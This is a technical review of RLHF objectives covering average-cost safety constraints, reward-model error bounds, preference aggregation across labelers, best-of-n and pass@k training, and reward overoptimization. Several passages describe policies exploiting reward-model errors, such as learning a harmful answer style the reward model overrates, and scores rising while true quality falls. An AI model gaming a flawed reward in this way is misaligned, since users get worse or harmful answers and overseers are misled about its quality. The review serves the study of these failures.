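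When a safety limit applies to the average answer instead of every answer, safe answers can make up for dangerous ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although half of its answers are unsafe. Policy A would also pass. If we reverse the sign of its scores to get costs, its average cost is −0.899, and with no safety margin it would keep passing until the disaster's cost exceeded 999.

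Peng and colleagues also tested this in training. They started with a model that met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint made it no safer, because the limit was already met and training could optimize for helpfulness. The number of unsafe answers fell when they replaced C with max(C, 0), which counts every safe answer as zero. This new cost is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero for every answer. An average limit of zero on the new cost is therefore equivalent to the strict goal, and Policy A fails it with an average of 0.1.

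This shows that the problem with the average constraint is that low-cost responses can offset harmful ones, which a different cost function can prevent. The new cost function doesn't solve the sampling problem, since a disaster that never appears in training still adds nothing to the estimated average. A language model also can't bring the average cost to exactly zero, so in practice the new function penalizes the average amount of harm.

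Safe RLHF also does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the model meets this limit with high probability, but the limit still applies to expected cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that expected cost is only one statistic of the cost distribution and propose constraining the whole distribution, including its tail.

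### What a low reward-model error guarantees

Developers judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a low average error guarantees about a policy that maximizes the learned reward. The paper measures the policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy under the true reward, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible policies. It calls a training data distribution D safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on D leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

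If D gives every prompt and answer some probability, then a small enough average error ε makes D safe. But the sufficient value of ε is proportional to the minimum probability in D, that of the rarest prompt–answer pair. If that pair makes up one in a billion of the data and the regret limit is 10%, ε must be below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the range of the reward to meet this condition. The bound is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof couldn't relax it much.

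For any fixed bound ε on the reward model's average error, many realistic training distributions are unsafe. If the answers a bad policy uses make up less than ε of the training data, a reward model can give them the highest reward and score everything else perfectly. Its average error stays below ε, but the policy that maximizes its reward is the bad one. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data contain plenty of ordinary harmful answers with low scores, but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If the reward model mistakenly gives that style a high score, its average error hardly changes, and the policy can learn to answer in that style.

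More data of the same kind may not help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose answers don't overlap, no distribution of training data is safe, because the answers of at least one of those policies must make up ε or less of the data. If ε is 1%, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer are enough to make every distribution unsafe.

KL regularization reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data cover everything and the average error is small enough, the trained policy has lower regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy is already optimal for the true reward with the KL penalty included. But they also prove that in RLHF, if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy gives rarely enough, comparisons sampled from that policy are unsafe training data, even with the KL penalty.

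At the optimum, a bad answer with starting probability p gets most of the policy's probability once the reward model scores it more than about β log(1/p) points above the normal answers. With β = 0.1 and p at one in a trillion, that threshold is only 2.8 points. The penalty does protect against smaller mistakes. If the bad answer scores 2 points above the normal ones, its probability stays below 0.05%. But making the answer another thousand times rarer raises the threshold by only 0.7 points, while the answer's share of the training data falls by a factor of a thousand. For sufficiently rare answers, a mistake can therefore be large enough to outweigh the penalty and still barely affect the average error. How often reward models make such large mistakes depends on how heavy the tail of their errors is.

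Fluri and colleagues describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. They define safety by the worst case over reward models, so a single bad reward model makes a data distribution unsafe, no matter how unlikely training is to produce that model. Neural networks often do better than worst-case analysis suggests. The theorems also assume that the policy reaches the optimum for the learned reward. Real training relies on sampled answers, and it will almost never sample one with a probability of one in a trillion. It could still reach such an answer gradually, if slightly unusual answers earn slightly higher rewards and each step makes the next more likely.

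Even when the data are safe by this definition, the guarantee covers only the average score. Suppose the best possible policy scores 1 on average and the worst scores −100. Policy A then has a regret of 0.1%, half that of policy B, and would meet a limit of 1% even though it causes a disaster in one answer out of 1,000.

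## Does RLHF even maximize the average over people?

The RLHF objective averages reward over prompts and sampled answers, not over people. Developers usually fit one reward model to the pooled comparisons of many labelers. When the labelers want different things, a policy that maximizes this reward may not maximize their average satisfaction.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, X and Y. Most users slightly prefer X, while the rest strongly prefer Y.

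| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of users | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value to 40% of users | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.9 |
| Comparisons won, if everyone picks their favorite | 60% | 40% |

Because 60% of users prefer X to Y, the reward model scores X higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. With a weak KL penalty, RLHF therefore gives nearly everyone X, although Y has both the higher average and the higher minimum. More comparisons wouldn't help, because they don't measure how strongly users prefer a response, and the 60% who prefer X hardly care which one they get.

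### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from pooled comparisons. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model can't see, such as who the labeler is. With unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, they prove, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule:

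$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

Here A is the set of possible answers and p(a, b) is the probability that a random labeler chooses a over b, so an answer's Borda count is its average win rate.

With only two answers, this is the same as majority voting. With more, the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose the data also include an answer Z, which the 60% rank last and the 40% rank between Y and X. X still beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. But Y beats Z every time, so its average win rate against the other two is 70%, and the reward model now ranks Y first. Y, the better answer, wins only because Z is in the data, since nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed.

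The rule also gives labelers a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to like Z more than Y, Y's average win rate would fall to 40% and X would win again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when disagreement resembles random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The two rankings can differ when people disagree much more about some answers than about others. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Those from high-income families would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This change helps most users slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grant.

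Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, any fixed method will fail to rank answers by average utility for some populations. They also caution that average utility isn't always the better guide, since it can favor a small group with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

Hidden context can affect safety. In a public dataset from Anthropic, labelers judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. They then trained a model to predict a distribution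 of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the 1% quantile of that distribution. This reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The test covered only reward models, so a chatbot trained on these scores might improve by more or less.

### Distortion

How much average satisfaction can pooling lose? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer this with a measure called distortion. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with s times the difference in utility in place of the reward gap. The number s (β in the paper) measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. The distortion of a training method is

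$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

in the limit of unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that for some populations people get only a fifth of the satisfaction they could have had. When there is a KL limit, the best achievable policy must respect it too.

Inconsistent choices help here, because people are less consistent when they care less. In the example with X and Y, if s is 10, the 60% choose X only 73% of the time, while the 40% choose Y almost every time, so Y wins 56% of the pooled comparisons. X wins only when s is above about 16.

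Inconsistency doesn't reveal everything, however. For s = 10, suppose about 4.8% of people value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50. Answer a has five times the average utility of any other, but the data look like coin flips and no method can identify it. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that, if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

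$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is close to s/2 when s is large. Their bounds for large s are:

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about s and s²/4 | at least exponential in s |

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the method that does best in this analysis, has no reward model that scores each answer separately. It looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy within the KL limit. This limits NLHF's loss because its answers must also win at least half of their comparisons against those of the policy with the highest average utility.

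Despite its better guarantee, NLHF can still give a worse result than RLHF. When everyone reliably picks their favorite, both RLHF and NLHF choose X over Y. Adding Z makes RLHF switch to the better answer, but NLHF still chooses X.

The exponential loss comes from an unusual population. In one example, s = 10 and there are three answers, a, b and c. One person in 4,000 values b at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which beats both a and b more than 99.9% of the time. The small minority's votes give b slightly more wins against c than a gets, so b receives a higher reward than a. If the starting policy almost never gives c, the KL limit prevents training from making c common, and RLHF favors b over a even though b's average utility is about 1/400 of a's.

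Here the labelers mostly judge an answer that the starting policy almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the starting policy itself, as they do in the standard account of RLHF.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, covers that case. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the data and the starting policy. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting policy. If no answer is more than a thousand times as common in the data as in the starting policy, B is only about 7. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards is of order sB, ignoring logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order s,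 the best possible up to a constant factor.

This is a good answer to the claim that RLHF fails exponentially whenever people disagree. It also gives developers a reason to collect comparisons on their own model's answers instead of reusing data from other models. But the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* overstates the theorem when it calls the matched result nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The theorem compares RLHF with the best guarantee any method can give, and at s = 10 that guarantee is a fifth of the achievable average.

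### Maximizing for the worst-off group

Even a method that did maximize average utility could leave some people with very little. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited feedback budget. It proves that the division with the highest average utility can leave one group with almost none, even when another division would meet every group's needs.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, maximize the satisfaction of the worst-off group instead. If r_u is the reward model of group u, the goal is

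$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where β is again the weight of the KL penalty. Developers often don't know who belongs to which group, so the algorithm begins by sorting the labelers. It assigns each labeler to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on its own labelers, and repeats until the groups settle. Training the policy then also proceeds in rounds. In each round, the software calculates every group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to please the group with the lowest.

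Without a KL penalty, this rule gives Y about 91% of the time and X about 9%, so both groups get 0.91. This is slightly better for the worst-off group than always giving Y, which leaves the 60% with 0.9, but the average falls from 0.94 to 0.91.

MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum only over groups, and each group's score is still an average over prompts and answers. If policy A's rare disasters affect every group equally, MaxMin-RLHF would rank A above the disaster-free policy B, just as ordinary RLHF would.

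The method also needs a rule for putting the groups on a common scale, because comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to an added constant. If we add 10 to all of one group's scores, they fit that group's data equally well, but a different group may then count as worst off.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated labelers from three pairs of groups with different tastes. A single reward model trained on one pair at a ratio of 10 to 1 predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42%, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. The table gives the win rates in percent for each group, with the majority first where the groups in a pair are unequal in size.

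| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10-to-1 model by 10 to 15 points for the minority. But MaxMin-RLHF's users seem to have been evenly split between the groups, so the fairer comparison is with the equal-groups row, where the second group gains 2 to 8 points. The majority loses little or nothing. Its best result with a single reward model, at any ratio, was at most about one point higher than with MaxMin-RLHF, a difference far too small to measure with 50 prompts. The majority would probably lose more where the groups' wishes conflict more directly.

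*MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable in training and computationally demanding, since it needs several reward models. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) points out that the worst-off group is often small, so its reward model has little data to learn from. SharedRep-RLHF instead trains part of the reward model on everyone's comparisons and only the last layer separately for each group. In a test on film reviews where the minority supplied 1% of the data, the minority's average score was 0.687, compared with 0.590 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.808 when training used the true rewards. On math problems, SharedRep-RLHF did much better with minorities of 10% or less, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%.

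Training a policy on the lowest group reward may not produce the best result for the worst-off group. In the *APPA* (2026) tests, a policy trained this way treated groups fairly evenly, but its worst-off group's score and its average score were both lower than under a rule that combined the groups' rewards adaptively.

These methods all look for one policy that suits everyone. A system that knows which group a user belongs to could give X to the 60% and Y to the 40%, for an average of 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this approach to extend NLHF's guarantee to every group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for serving the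 coffees at random. NLHF was therefore worse than no training for the worst-off group, although it raised the average over everyone. The simulated tasters always chose the coffee they had rated higher. The theory gives no finite bound for that case, so real populations may be much easier than the worst case.

However, a bad coffee does little harm, and a score based on users' satisfaction doesn't count harm to anyone else. If one group of users wants instructions for a weapon, a policy that gives each group its favorite answer will provide them. MaxMin-RLHF could also provide them if refusals made that group the worst off.

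## What changes when the best of several answers is used?

So far, this report has mostly assumed that the user receives a single random answer from the trained policy. Many systems instead use best-of-n sampling or something similar. A coding tool, for example, might write ten programs and keep one that passes its tests. The result then depends on the upper end of the policy's distribution of answer quality, and the policy with the best average doesn't always have the best upper end.

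### The distribution of the best of n

The highest score among n randomly drawn answers is an order statistic. We can find its distribution by replacing each answer's score with its rank u, the share of the policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare enough to ignore, a random answer's rank is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has rank at most u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. With n = 16, the user gets an answer from the bottom half only once in 65,536 times.

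The win rate is the probability that the best of n beats a single random answer from the same policy. An answer of rank u beats a random one with probability u, and the rank of the best answer has density nuⁿ⁻¹, the derivative of uⁿ. The win rate is therefore

$$\int_0^1 u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give a quicker argument in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Each of n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so any one of them beats the other n with probability 1/(n + 1). The best of those n therefore has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against it. This is about 94% for n = 16, and doubling n to 32 raises it only to 97%.

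The same density gives the KL divergence from the original policy:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, this KL divergence is about 1.84 nats (the unit when natural logarithms are used). It grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, just as n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. As n grows, the best of n is almost always the good answer, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate approaches only 75%, because a single answer is just as good half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

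Both formulas are nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to repeat a text, as with most long answers. They are less accurate for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where draws often repeat. Published comparisons that used the KL formula have therefore overstated how far best-of-n moved from its starting policy.

Best-of-n also limits how much an answer's probability can grow. An answer with starting probability p can be chosen only if it appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most np. With n = 16, an answer with a starting probability of one in a trillion stays below 16 in a trillion, however highly the reward model scores it. Ideal RLHF has no such limit, since a large enough scoring error can give an equally rare answer most of the policy's probability. The limit doesn't help with scoring errors on answers common enough to appear among the n draws.

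Best-of-n also doesn't set a minimum quality, since the user gets a bad answer if all n are bad. An alternative that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat keeps sampling until an answer's score reaches a threshold. If a share w of answers reaches it, the average number of tries is 1/w, the win rate is 1 − w/2 and the KL divergence is log(1/w). An average of 16 tries gives a win rate of 97% and a KL divergence of 2.77 nats. Compared with best-of-n, rewind-and-repeat gets more reward from the same average number of samples and guarantees a minimum score, but it moves further from the starting policy.

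### Training for one answer and using many

Training usually maximizes the expected score of one answer, even when the finished system will choose among many. These two objectives can conflict across prompts, although on any single prompt a higher chance of success p also means a higher pass@k. For example, one model might always solve half of its problems and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first has the better pass@1, 50% against 40%, but with eight tries per problem it still solves 50%, while the second solves 98%.

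Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, show a milder version of this in a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on programming contest problems with GRPO, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. Pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The same pattern appeared on a second set of coding problems. The trained model's answers were also less varied, which suggests that some correct solutions, rare before training, had become almost unreachable.

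### Training on pass@k and max@k

An obvious remedy is to train on pass@k itself. For a prompt with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p$$

When training optimizes the best of k answers, the direction of improvement for each prompt is the same as in ordinary training, but its weight changes. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) gives the weight as k times the probability that the other k − 1 answers all fail, because an extra success matters only if no other answer has succeeded.

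The same paper shows that GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, doesn't maximize average success either. Without clipping or the KL penalty, and with many samples per prompt, it maximizes 2 arcsin(√p) for each prompt, which gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table compares the weights, and only the differences within a column matter.

| Success rate p | Average success | GRPO | pass@8 |
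|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 0.0000008 |

With k = 8, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time gets a weight of about 3.8, and one it solves 90% of the time gets almost no weight. The weight is above 1 only when the success rate is below about 26%.

Walder and Karkhanis turned this into a practical algorithm by drawing n answers to each prompt and averaging over every possible group of k. In its basic form, a correct answer gets a reward of k/n. A wrong answer gets k/n times the probability that k − 1 of the other answers, chosen at random, include a correct one. Suppose n is 16 and k is 8. If two of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.37. If ten are correct, every group of eight contains a correct answer, so all answers get 0.5 and the reward no longer favors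 correct ones.

They trained two open models on math and on coding, and tested them on new problems. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model and task | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@16, trained with k = 1 | pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, math | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, math | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
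| Gemma2-9B, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

Training for eight tries (k = 8) lowered pass@1 by between 1.5 and 4 points and raised pass@16 by between 5 and 11 points. The drop in pass@1 was avoidable in at least one setting. When Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 after that, pass@k improved for every k above 1 and pass@1 didn't suffer. On a set of hard visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, training with k = 8 was better on both measures. Gemma2-9B stalled at a pass@1 of 2% with ordinary training but reached 27% with k = 8. A model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and the pass@k objective seems to help it find its first solutions.

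Max@k, the continuous version of pass@k, is the expected highest score among k answers. To save computation, most training systems reuse answers sampled from a slightly older version of the policy. Bagirov and colleagues extended max@k training to these answers, and their method improved max@k by up to 3.7 percentage points over other methods.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce the noise in the gradient. The version that Walder and Karkhanis used in their experiments credits each answer with the amount by which it raises the best score in its group. This credit is never negative, so it contains a constant offset that adds noise and no information. Takashiro and colleagues remove the offset by crediting each answer with the average best score of groups that contain it, minus the average best score of groups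 that don't. An approximate measure of gradient variance was 77.4% lower by the end of training. Compared with the earlier method, pass@256 on five math benchmarks was 5.2% higher for one model and 2.4% higher for another. Plain GRPO was still competitive when the test allowed only a few tries.

### Fitting the reward to the selection method

Pass@k training requires a way to recognize a correct answer. For chatbots, quality is a matter of degree, and a reward model selects the answer. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *InfAlign* that, for any method of choosing among answers, there is a transformed reward for which ordinary RLHF finds the best policy to use with that method. Finding the exact transformation is impractical for a large model, so they approximate it by replacing each reward with its rank among 100 answers from the starting policy to the same prompt, then applying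 an exponential function to the rank. They then run ordinary RLHF on the result.

For best-of-4, the function e^(10u) worked well. It gives the median answer a reward of about 148 and the top answer about 22,000, so nearly all the incentive is to produce excellent answers. For worst-of-4, where an attacker samples four answers and keeps the most harmful one, the function used was −e^(−10u). It gives the worst answer a reward of −1, the median −0.007 and the top almost 0, so nearly all the incentive is to avoid the worst answers.

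Balashankar and colleagues applied the same selection method to the trained model and the starting model, then counted how often the trained model won. Compared with the best existing method, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries, and the worst-of-4 win rate for harmlessness was up to 5% higher. A larger language model judged the answers and agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

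Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, distinguish between the score used to pick an answer and the true reward of the answer picked. Their training maximizes the true reward, so the policy can partly adapt to the selector's mistakes. When they trained Gemma 2B, another small open model, on competition math, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 rose from 60.0% to 67.0%, and the share for which the selected answer was correct rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. Before this training, the selector picked a wrong answer on more than half of the problems for which a correct one was available.

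### Why training on pass@k can lower pass@1

The drop in pass@1 in Walder and Karkhanis's table is puzzling, because the pass@k and pass@1 gradients for any one prompt point in the same direction. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to negative interference between prompts. All prompts share the same network, so a change that helps the model with one prompt can make it worse at another.

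Let J₁ be the average pass@1 over all prompts and Jₖ the average pass@k. For each prompt x, define an agreement score a(x) as the inner product of that prompt's own gradient, ∇p(x), with ∇J₁. The score is positive if improving the model on x also tends to improve average success, and negative if it tends to reduce it. Barakat and colleagues show that

$$\langle\nabla J_k,\nabla J_1\rangle=\mathbb{E}_x\big[k(1-p(x))^{k-1}\,a(x)\big]$$

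If this weighted average is negative, a small enough step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1. With equal weights, the average of a(x) is the squared length of ∇J₁, which can't be negative. The two objectives therefore conflict only if low or negative values of a(x) are concentrated among the prompts that the model solves less often, and the extra weight on those prompts is enough to make the weighted average negative.

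Suppose 90% of a model's prompts are easy and 10% are hard, and the model solves an easy prompt 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. One training step raises success on the hard prompts to 15% but lowers it on the easy ones to 89%. Pass@1 falls from 82.0% to 81.6%, but pass@8 rises from 95.7% to 97.3%, because the model still almost always solves an easy prompt within eight tries.

Barakat and colleagues looked for this conflict in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Agreement scores were mostly negative for the hard math problems and mostly positive for the easy ones, and the overall gradients conflicted. This is weak evidence about ordinary training, because they left out problems of medium difficulty and measured gradients in only the final hidden layer.

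A full training experiment gives better evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct was trained on pass@8 in five runs, each with 2,000 problems, and tested on 500 others. On average, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of pass@8 and pass@1 were slightly aligned at the start (cosine 0.03) but became increasingly opposed, with a cosine of −0.25 at the end. Because pass@1 fell below its level before training, this is a stronger result than a gap between two trained models.

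In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) found no such trade-off. When they used pass@k to continue training models that had already had ordinary training, pass@k improved and pass@1 held steady or rose. Another round of ordinary training then raised pass@1 further, and a 7-billion-parameter model overtook GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of logic puzzles. Barakat and colleagues' theory allows for both results, because the conflict depends on how the hard prompts interact with the rest. Barakat and colleagues suggest checking this interaction in the training data and being cautious about large values of k, which put even more weight on the hardest prompts.

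### What happens to the other k − 1 answers

A best-of-k objective scores a set of k answers by the best one, so it makes no difference how bad the other k − 1 are. For example, policy A scores 1 except for disasters, which score −100, while policy B always scores 0.8. A has a higher average score than B only if fewer than 0.2% of A's answers are disasters. But A still has a higher expected best of ten when 53% of its answers are disasters.

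This calculation shows what the objective allows, but not whether training would produce such a model. The pass@k and max@k experiments above show that the average answer can get worse, but they used math, coding and puzzles, where a failed attempt does no harm. The objective suggests that the discarded answers could also become more dangerous, but these experiments didn't test that.

If the inference is right, safety depends on the check that picks the answer. Suppose a check approves every good answer and 5% of harmful ones, and the system shows one of the approved answers at random. One model gives good answers 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the rest of their answers are harmful. Their pass@8 rates look similar, at nearly 100% and 94%. But 0.6% of the answers that users see from the first model are harmful, compared with about 10% from the second. Chow and colleagues'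 selector often missed correct answers to math problems, which suggests that a learned check may not be reliable enough.

Even a perfect check doesn't help if the attempts themselves have consequences. A discarded program that never ran outside a test environment does no harm, but an agent that sends a payment on each attempt has already sent it before the check compares the results. The check also has to run every time. Barakat and colleagues note that many systems can't practically make several attempts, lack a reliable check for some prompts, or need to fall back on a single answer. An attacker who can sample the model directly will skip the check and keep the worst answer.

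Training for consistency would instead favor prompts that the model already solves reliably. The probability that all k answers succeed is pᵏ, so its gradient weight is kpᵏ⁻¹, the mirror image of the weight for pass@k. With k = 8, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.8, and one that it solves 10% of the time gets almost none. The closest experiment is the worst-of-4 training by Balashankar and colleagues. Its win rate measures how often the trained model's worst answer was better than the starting model's worst, not how harmful either answer was.

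## Why does selecting for high reward also select for errors in the reward?

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and picking the highest score favors both. Write V for an answer's true reward, U for its proxy reward and W for the reward model's error:

$$U=V+W$$

Even if the errors average zero over all the answers a policy gives, they don't average zero over the answers that win.

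### Normally distributed errors

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score, which is their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected proxy score of 3.55. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of this score on average. The expected true quality of the chosen answer is therefore 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the answer had been chosen by true quality.

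The general formula for normal distributions with mean zero appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022):

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(W)}$$

If the errors vary twice as much as quality does, the best of 100 answers scores 5.61 but has a true quality of only 1.12, a fifth of its score.

More selection still improves the answers in this case. With equal variances, the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers has an expected true quality of 2.72, compared with 1.77 for the highest-scoring of 100, although the proxy score rises by more than the true quality does. Independent normal errors therefore can't explain why strong optimization sometimes makes answers worse.

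### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes when very large errors are more common than equally large differences in quality. Suppose quality is still normally distributed, but the error exceeds w with probability 1/w³, for any w of at least 1. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

| Proxy score | Share of answers scoring at least this much | Expected true quality at this score |
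|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1 in 90 | 1.1 |
| 10 | about 1 in 900 | 0.4 |
| 20 | about 1 in 8,000 | 0.2 |
| 100 | about 1 in a million | 0.04 |

An answer that scores 100 is almost always an ordinary one whose score has a very large error, because a quality of even 10 is practically impossible. The highest-scoring of a million answers is therefore hardly better than a random answer, although the highest-scoring of 100 is clearly better.

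In this example, the winner is never worse than average because the error is unrelated to quality. Selection does worse than picking an answer at random only if large errors tend to occur on bad answers.

### Overoptimization in experiments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

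Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fit were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

with different values of a and b for each method and reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

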